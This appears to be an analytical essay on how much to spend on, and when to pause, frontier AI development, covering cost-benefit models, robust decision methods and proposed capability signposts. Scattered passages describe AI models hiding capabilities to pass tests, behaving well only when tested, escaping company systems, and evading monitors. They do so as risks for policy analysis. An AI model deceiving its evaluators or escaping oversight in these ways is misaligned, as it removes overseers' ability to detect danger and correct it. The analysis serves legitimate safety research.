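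In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which has never happened. In place of frequency data, they suggest using near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, statistical extrapolation, and trends such as the growth of AI capabilities. Most of their probabilities come from the judgements of Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who analysed argument failure. He put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On those figures, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

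These estimates could be badly wrong without changing the decision. Shulman and Thornley point out that a risk above some low value is often enough to justify the recommended policy, so it is useful to ask how low the risk would have to be before the policy stopped being worthwhile.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

To compare safety with its cost, analysts must express both in the same units. US government agencies use the value of a statistical life, the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists estimate these figures by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra pay they want for dangerous work.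 The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes:

1. They propose a ten-year American programme that includes vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
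2. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

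The programme passes a cost-benefit test even though the calculation excludes benefits to people outside the United States. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the worlds that fit our present evidence, but this restates the estimate without supporting it. Even so, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by only about 0.06 points.

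The argument is better for pandemics. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, even if no worse pandemic is possible. AI has no comparable record, but it accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme. At the values above, spending that much is justified if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least about 1 in 65,000.

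### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing that risk. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, though Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount to give up.

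If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person. This is more than the country's annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum is less unreasonable than this comparison suggests, because it protects all of a person's remaining years and could be spread over a decade or two. But the $10 million figure comes from people's attitudes to risks of around 1 in 10,000, and nobody has observed what they would pay to avoid a risk a hundred times larger.

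Willingness to pay is only part of the answer, since the money also has to buy some safety. Jones's short formula for the ratio of safety spending to ordinary consumption multiplies three factors:

- **Effectiveness, 0.01.** If everyone spends 1% more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01% of itself, for example from 1% to 0.9999%.
- **Risk, 1%.** This is the chance of extinction over the next two decades, well below the median answers in surveys of AI researchers.
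- **Value of life, 180.** A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP. Jones chose the factors as rough lower bounds.

His full model has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Half of that risk cannot be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, and each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

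| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Only a tenth of the risk is removable | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The zeros occur where the first dollar spent on safety would do less good than the consumption it replaces. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety at the baseline, but only 30 cents' worth if the risk is ten times smaller.

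Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk between zero and 2%. Spending nothing was best in 33.1% of the runs, and spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65.1%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so 33.1% is not the probability that spending nothing is right. A government has to pick one level of spending without knowing which run resembles the real world.

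The jump from 1.8% to 15.8% comes mostly from the effectiveness factor, which nobody has measured. At the best level of spending in the full model, it is 0.275, more than 27 times the figure in the short formula. In the United States, 15.8% of GDP is about $4.4 trillion a year, while Shulman and Thornley could think of AI safety projects costing perhaps $1 billion a year. They priced specific work, whereas Jones assumed that more money would always buy more safety. His model is good evidence that present spending is too low if useful projects lack funds, but it doesn't show how much money researchers could use.

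### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on time rather than money. He has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, but here he emphasises that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as is usual.

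In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of disaster, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, which holds only when x is below about 33%.

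Bostrom's next model adds delay to the choice between "now" and "never", since researchers may be able to make AI safer in the meantime. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of disaster by some fraction of its current level, but some people die before they can benefit. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18%, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. About 2.5% of people in the model die each year, so the gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

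In the results below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the longest delays come when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves so fast that researchers soon finish most of the work.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch |
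|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch | None |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

Discounting gives later years less weight. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years and one of 40 counts for about 18, so the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to about 72%. Both assumptions are debatable, and they change the best choice. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch at once without discounting, never to launch with discounting, and to launch at once if life after launch is also twice as good.

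The model also overstates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year, a third of the model's 2.5%. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die soon. With a more realistic death rate, the best delay in the first row would be several years instead of eight months.

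Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, then more slowly. Under these assumptions, the best course is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that capability quickly and then pausing for between a few months and a few years before full deployment.

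OpenAI's experience partly supports the idea that developers learn most from the actual system, since its staff found new kinds of failure only when they used a model trained for long tasks. But the September incident shows why the pause might not be safe. Bostrom's model puts nearly all the danger from the system itself at launch, and OpenAI's research model reached the internet while still unreleased. He does test a version in which the world becomes more dangerous during the pause, which shortens the best pause. If an unreleased system can escape, that is also a reason to slow down before building it.

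### Two questions about the same danger

Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jones assumes that AI will arrive on a fixed schedule and asks how much to spend on safety before then, while Bostrom takes the rate of safety progress as given and asks when to launch. In an earlier paper, Jones addressed a question closer to Bostrom's and found that people should accept fairly large risks if AI would also help them live longer.

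The kind of spending Jones recommends could improve the choices in Bostrom's model. With a starting risk of 50%, raising safety progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk remaining at launch from about 19% to about 3%. More safety research could therefore satisfy people who want superintelligence soon and those who fear it.

Better safety can also lead people to take gambles they would otherwise have refused. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that developers who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. If a safety technique cut the risk from 60% to 30%, such a developer might launch when they otherwise would not have.

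Neither Jones nor Bostrom models whether to postpone a single training run or release, a decision AI companies face every few months. The same method can still give a break-even point for it. Lowering the chance that every American dies by one in a million saves 330 lives on average, worth $3.3 billion at $10 million each. If a three-month delay deprived Americans of $10 billion in benefits, it would break even if it lowered that chance by about three in a million.

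Nobody can measure a change that small, and it is uncertain whether a pause by one company would even lower the risk rather than raise it, because a less careful rival might take the lead. Safety research is less likely to backfire, despite Binder's warning, so the expected-value case for funding it is stronger than the case for any particular pause.

### Who counts, and who consents?

Both models leave out future generations at baseline. Jones does this to show that even selfish people would want to spend heavily, so including future people only strengthens his conclusion. The omission matters more in Bostrom's model because extinction would prevent every later life, while a delay would not.

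The advice to hurry does not hold for people with even a modest concern for future generations. In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to benefit future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the recommended delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

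In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to this omission and two others. Bostrom counts people's welfare, but many people also have preferences about other things, including what happens to humanity after they die. Bostrom also doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks unanimous consent would be too much to ask, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

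Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the online discussion. He said he was working out what follows from one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible position but was not the view he would endorse all things considered. He added that concern for one's children may favour delay, but concern for one's parents favours speed. On consent, he said that an analysis of an operation can benefit a patient no matter who makes the final decision. He had chosen the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk.

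Those are fair replies to someone who objects to his doing the calculation at all, but they are a weaker defence of the paper's advice, which many readers will take as a recommendation to everyone. Häggström's demand for consent is also persuasive when applied to a company acting alone, because it would be imposing the operation on billions of people, many of whom might refuse it. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, but it leaves later generations able to choose.

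The commenter who reran the model also pointed out that averaging can obscure how horrifying a policy is. The simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models account for more factors.

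The distribution of benefits raises a similar problem. If only one person in ten got the longer life and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 77%, even though nine people in ten would be accepting that risk for no gain.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

An expected-value calculation can fail to give a finite answer when the possible loss has no limit. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1-in-100 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total depends entirely on where the analyst stops. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change in 2009. If the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes fall too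 slowly, the expected loss is unlimited, and people should apparently pay almost anything to reduce it.

A very large but finite loss causes a similar problem. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. The claim holds only if at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, nearly all of them in the future. Häggström had written in 2016 that he was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy.

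In philosophy, fanaticism means letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh every ordinary consideration. Its defenders argue that rejecting it also has awkward consequences. Most people would give up a certain rescue of one person for a 99% chance of saving ten. They might then accept a slightly lower chance of saving 100, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible, but after enough of them, a person has given up the certain rescue for a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people. Anyone who rejects that result has to refuse at least one exchange that offers to save ten times as many people at almost the same odds.

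Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem for practical purposes. They argue that a policy built on the value of all future lives "overshoots", because it would demand extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and no democracy would keep it. Cost-benefit analysis relies on what living people would pay, which limits the sacrifices it can recommend. Jones's model is limited in a similar way, because the worst loss it counts is the death of everyone now alive. When the risk is as low as 0.1%, the model's optimal spending is zero.

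If the risk from frontier AI is anywhere near 1%, decisions about it don't depend on settling this debate, because 1% is not a tiny probability. The debate matters more for a measure that might reduce the risk by one in a billion. An error in the analyst's reasoning is much more likely than an effect that small, so multiplying the estimated effect by 10¹⁶ future lives produces a number too unreliable to use.

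### The value of waiting

A calculation that compares only "go ahead" with "never" can also leave out the best option. The invented activity above yields 100 if it is harmless and loses 1,000 if it is harmful. If the chance of harm is 5%, going ahead has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than the zero from never going ahead.

Suppose that a year of research would reveal whether the activity is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. After the research, the decision-maker goes ahead only if the activity is harmless. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, nearly twice as much as going ahead at once, even though the risk was low enough to justify starting without the research.

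Waiting is valuable here because the harm is irreversible. If people could stop the activity early if it proved harmful, and lose only 20, going ahead at once would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 = 94, and they could learn by trying it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this question for transformative technologies in 2024 and found, in Jones's summary, that the best policy can be to delay adoption if the damage cannot be undone. The expected-value approach can therefore support a moratorium without giving the worst case extra weight, provided people learn something while they wait.

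Bostrom includes learning of this kind in one version of his model. Developers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by a fifth. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. The right plan is therefore a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe still passes four times out of five. They still improve the expected result, as long as the people in charge act on them.

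That condition is realistic for some failures, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. But a model that recognises a test may behave well until it is released. If a year of testing reveals nothing, the decision-maker in the example still faces the same 5% risk but gets a smaller benefit, and the expected value of going ahead falls from 45 to 35.5.

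## The robust approach and what it recommends for frontier AI

An expected-value calculation needs at least a rough probability, and experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The robust approach postpones that argument by first looking for the futures in which each option would fail. People can often agree on what those futures are without agreeing on how likely they are. This could suit frontier AI, where Ziosi and colleagues see no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast.

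### How Robust Decision Making works

The best-developed version of the robust approach is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others developed at RAND. Its roots go back to a dispute there in 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Bankes later described how a model that can't predict may still help with a decision if analysts run it many times under different assumptions to see what follows.

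Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the analysis "backward", from a plan to the futures that matter to it:

1. The people involved list their options, the main uncertainties and their measures of success.
2. Analysts run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. Each run represents one plausible future.
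3. They use statistical software to find what the failures have in common.
4. The people involved revise the options to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test them again.
5. They choose signposts, which are trends or events to monitor, and settle in advance what they will do if one appears.

In 2007 RAND began applying the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's existing plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. Analysts tested the plan against 200 futures, and it failed in about 120 of them. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

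Nearly all the failures occurred when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Without all three, the plan did reasonably well. The analysts then tested a version with the same early investments in which the agency would check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit, and act if it had. This cut the failures to about 30. The plan the agency chose, which also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years, failed in 25.

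The original 120 failures don't imply a 60% chance of failure, because nobody had estimated how likely each future was. The failures were also simulated, so they are only as informative as the model's account of rain, aquifers and prices. But the agency won support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change, because they could agree to a check every five years without accepting a forecast.

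### Three rules that share a name

"Robust" can mean several things, and different meanings sometimes favor different options. One rule, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Under this rule, an option can be ruled out because it does far worse than the best alternative in a single possible future.

Another rule is to choose the option that does acceptably in the most futures. RDM analysts commonly use some form of this rule, and often define "acceptably" as keeping regret below a set level. The rule gives a terrible future no more weight than a mildly disappointing one.

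In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for people who can narrow the probabilities to a range but not to one figure. The rule is to work out each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This explains why most people prefer to bet on the urn known to be half red. A bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn from that urn has an expected value of $50. If the share of red balls in the other urn could be anything from none to all, a $100 bet on either red or blue has a lowest expected value of zero. The rule is the same as the ordinary expected-value approach when the range contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when every probability is allowed.

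### Three policies for AI

Suppose a government can let AI development continue, require it to halt at capability thresholds, or ban it. Nobody knows whether more capable AI is dangerous, or whether rival countries would follow the government's example. The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units, with regrets in brackets.

| Future | Continue | Halts at thresholds | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
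| Safe, rivals follow | 100 (0) | 80 (20) | 0 (100) |
| Safe, rivals don't follow | 100 (0) | 60 (40) | −20 (120) |
| Dangerous, rivals follow | −1,000 (1,000) | −50 (50) | 0 (0) |
| Dangerous, rivals don't follow | −1,000 (300) | −700 (0) | −900 (200) |
| **Largest regret so far** | **1,000** | **50** | **200** |
| Hidden danger, rivals follow | −1,000 (1,000) | −900 (900) | 0 (0) |
| **Largest regret with hidden danger** | **1,000** | **900** | **200** |

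The figures are based on the assumption that a halt gives up some of the benefit if AI is safe and, as long as rivals halt too, avoids most of the danger if it isn't. If AI is dangerous and rivals carry on, every policy ends badly. A country that kept building carefully might then be better able to defend itself than one that had stopped.

Before hidden danger is considered, halts have the smallest maximum regret, at 50. If a regret of up to 100 is acceptable, halts are acceptable in all four futures, while continuing and a ban are each acceptable in two. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the best policy is the one whose lowest expected value is highest. If rivals follow half the time and the probability of danger is somewhere between 1% and 50%, every policy has its lowest expected value at 50%: −450 for continuing, −152.5 for halts and −230 for a ban. Halts are therefore the best policy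 under all three rules, although someone who put the probability of danger at 1% and went by expected value would continue.

In the last future, a model passes every test and then causes a catastrophe, perhaps because it hid what it could do. The thresholds never trigger, so halts do almost as badly as continuing. Including this future raises the largest regret for halts from 50 to 900, which makes the ban the best choice under the regret rule. Halts are still best under the rule that counts acceptable futures, because they are acceptable in four of the five, against three for the ban. They also remain best under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, unless the range of probabilities for hidden danger extends above about 10%.

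### Who chooses the futures?

Adding a row changed the regret rule's result, and adding another could change it back. The new row might be a future in which a pandemic breaks out and only a more capable AI could stop it. If the payoffs there were 1,000 for continuing, 800 for halts and zero for a ban, the ban's largest regret would be 1,000, and the rule would select halts again because their largest regret is 900. The rule uses no probabilities, but anyone who decides which futures are plausible enough to include is making an unstated judgement about probability.

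Counting futures has a similar weakness, because splitting one possibility into several has the same effect as giving it more weight. If the analysts described three versions of hidden danger instead of one, the ban would be acceptable in five of the seven futures, while halts would be acceptable in only four.

Lempert and his colleagues have a good reply, which is that RDM postpones questions of probability but doesn't eliminate them. After finding the futures in which a plan fails, analysts ask what people would have to believe to prefer another plan. In the example, if rivals follow half the time, a ban has a higher expected value than halts only when the chance of hidden danger is above about 8%. That threshold hardly changes with the chance of ordinary danger. Officials choosing between those two policies can therefore stop arguing about AI risk in general and ask whether the chance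 that a model will pass every test and then cause a catastrophe is above about 8%.

RAND's study of American terrorism insurance shows how useful this can be. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of runs, and Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the official conclusion. To question that conclusion, people only had to doubt that a future Congress would pay nothing, without predicting what it would do. Congress renewed the guarantee.

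Analysts can also choose futures by a method that is harder to bias. In an early study of climate policy, RAND researchers used a computer to find the most varied set of futures that fitted economic theory and past data, 1,611 in all. But they also required new technologies to spread no faster than any had in the past, which is a sensible limit for power stations but a risky one for AI.

### Regret depends on what else is on the list

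Adding an option that nobody should choose can also change which policy the rule recommends. Suppose an adviser proposes a joint international laboratory. It would be worth 200 if rivals joined, however dangerous AI turned out to be. If they stayed out, it would be worth −300 in the safe future and −1,000 in the dangerous one. With hidden danger again set aside, the laboratory's largest regret is 400, so the rule rejects it. But because the laboratory would do so well in the dangerous future where rivals join, including it raises the regret of every other policy there. The largest regret for halts rises to 250 while the ban's stays at 200, so the rule switches to the ban, and a lobbyist who wanted a ban could get one by arguing for a laboratory.

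This is a defect in a rule that is supposed to pick the best option. It matters less in RDM, because participants are expected to revise the options after seeing how each one fails, and analysts use regret mainly to show them what they would give up with each choice. In this case, they might look for a way to get some of the laboratory's benefits without depending on rivals. They would still need to notice that the proposal had changed the ranking, which is easier with four options than with 400.

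### Futures that nobody imagined

RDM can test a plan only against futures that somebody has put into a model, and running the model more times doesn't help if every run leaves out the same thing. Carpenter and colleagues' scenario writers have the same problem. The water agency knew how rain becomes drinking water, but no comparable model links a more capable AI to its effects on the world.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, assumes that experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised". He recommends using several models instead of one and continuing to learn, so that a plan can change after a surprise. This works for a water shortage, which builds up over years and which the water agency survives. It helps much less if the first surprise is a catastrophe nobody can recover from. Against such a surprise, the robust approach can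 offer only general protection, such as moving more slowly, keeping backups and avoiding steps that can't be undone.

### What people have proposed for AI

Much of the advice in this tradition is about surviving trouble. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), addresses a race between countries towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If governments believe that the first country to develop AGI will dominate the rest for good, they have a reason to take desperate risks. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that an attack would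 gain less. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep future options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, makes a related case for putting resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy. In the invented example, this kind of preparation should improve the payoffs in the futures where rivals don't follow, whichever policy the government picks. It does much less about hidden danger in a country's own models.

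In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss "no-regrets" measures. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the report of the meeting, uses the term for steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI. It lists six options:

- defining advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research, with signposts to show when it is getting close
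- giving the government its own capacity to test models
- planning and war-gaming for misuse and loss of control
- secure channels through which AI companies can report incidents
- a central office to coordinate the government's response
- closer coordination with allies, especially those that make chips

None of these six measures has zero regret. Testing laboratories and war games cost money, and some of it would be wasted if AI turned out to be harmless. But that regret is small compared with facing a crisis without a plan, and the measures don't depend on who is right about timelines. They are easy to agree on partly because they leave out the hardest decision, which is whether to let a company train its next model. Adopting all six wouldn't settle that decision, but it would give officials better evidence for making it.

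Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the same way of thinking to AI companies. Mengesha credits the companies' policies with having triggers for stronger safeguards. But each company sets its own triggers, for one type of hazard at a time, and the policies concentrate on prevention. The companies have no agreed response, for instance, to a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself, or to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety controls. Mengesha calls such policies brittle because they work only if prevention succeeds.

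His remedy is a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans that set out what would make them act and what they would then do. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. He supports this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing once they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, because each expected the others to hold back.

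The events of August 2026 support Mengesha's diagnosis. OpenAI slowed its training when a trigger went off, and Anthropic saw no need to do the same. With a registry, each company would have seen the other's plans beforehand. That might not have changed what either did, and Mengesha concedes that companies could file plans they don't intend to carry out.

### Can anyone read the signposts in time?

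Halting at thresholds does best in most versions of the example, but it works only if somebody can tell when a threshold is approaching. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a signpost that AI companies could share. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would agree on a level of loss that none would go below until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

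In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and listing three drawbacks of a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. First, loss doesn't reflect what a model gains later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could adjust their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with the wrong aims.

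Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or thieves stole the methods, AI could advance very quickly. Larsen et al. still support the limit because it would provide more time and the companies could improve it later. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the loss as the only signpost. Kaplan also wants to track the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

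A more basic problem is that faster progress leaves less time to respond. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Suppose the companies had agreed to halt once the loss was 0.044 lower than it is now. They would have had two years to prepare at the old rate, but would have less than three and a half months at the new one. If they need six months to confirm a reading and agree on a response, the warning threshold must now be at least 0.078 above the danger point. At the old rate, 0.011 would have been enough.

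The acceleration may be partly an illusion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test data, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. When setting an alarm, it is worse to leave too narrow a margin, which makes the alarm useless, than too wide a one, which delays useful models by some months. But false alarms also do harm, as Mengesha points out, because people stop believing a signpost that is repeatedly triggered for nothing.

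Outsiders may not be able to read the signposts. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access to the company. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Both the evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers to report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

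More disclosure won't help if the measurements are getting worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may show only that the model learned in training to do well on them.

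Of Kaplan's measures, the ability to evade monitoring matters most to the choice between halts and a ban, because it bears directly on hidden danger. A model that evades a monitor in a test has shown that it can, but if it doesn't, it may have been unable to or may have held back. Developers could allow for this by halting both when they see that a model has crossed a threshold and when they no longer trust the tests enough to know whether it has.
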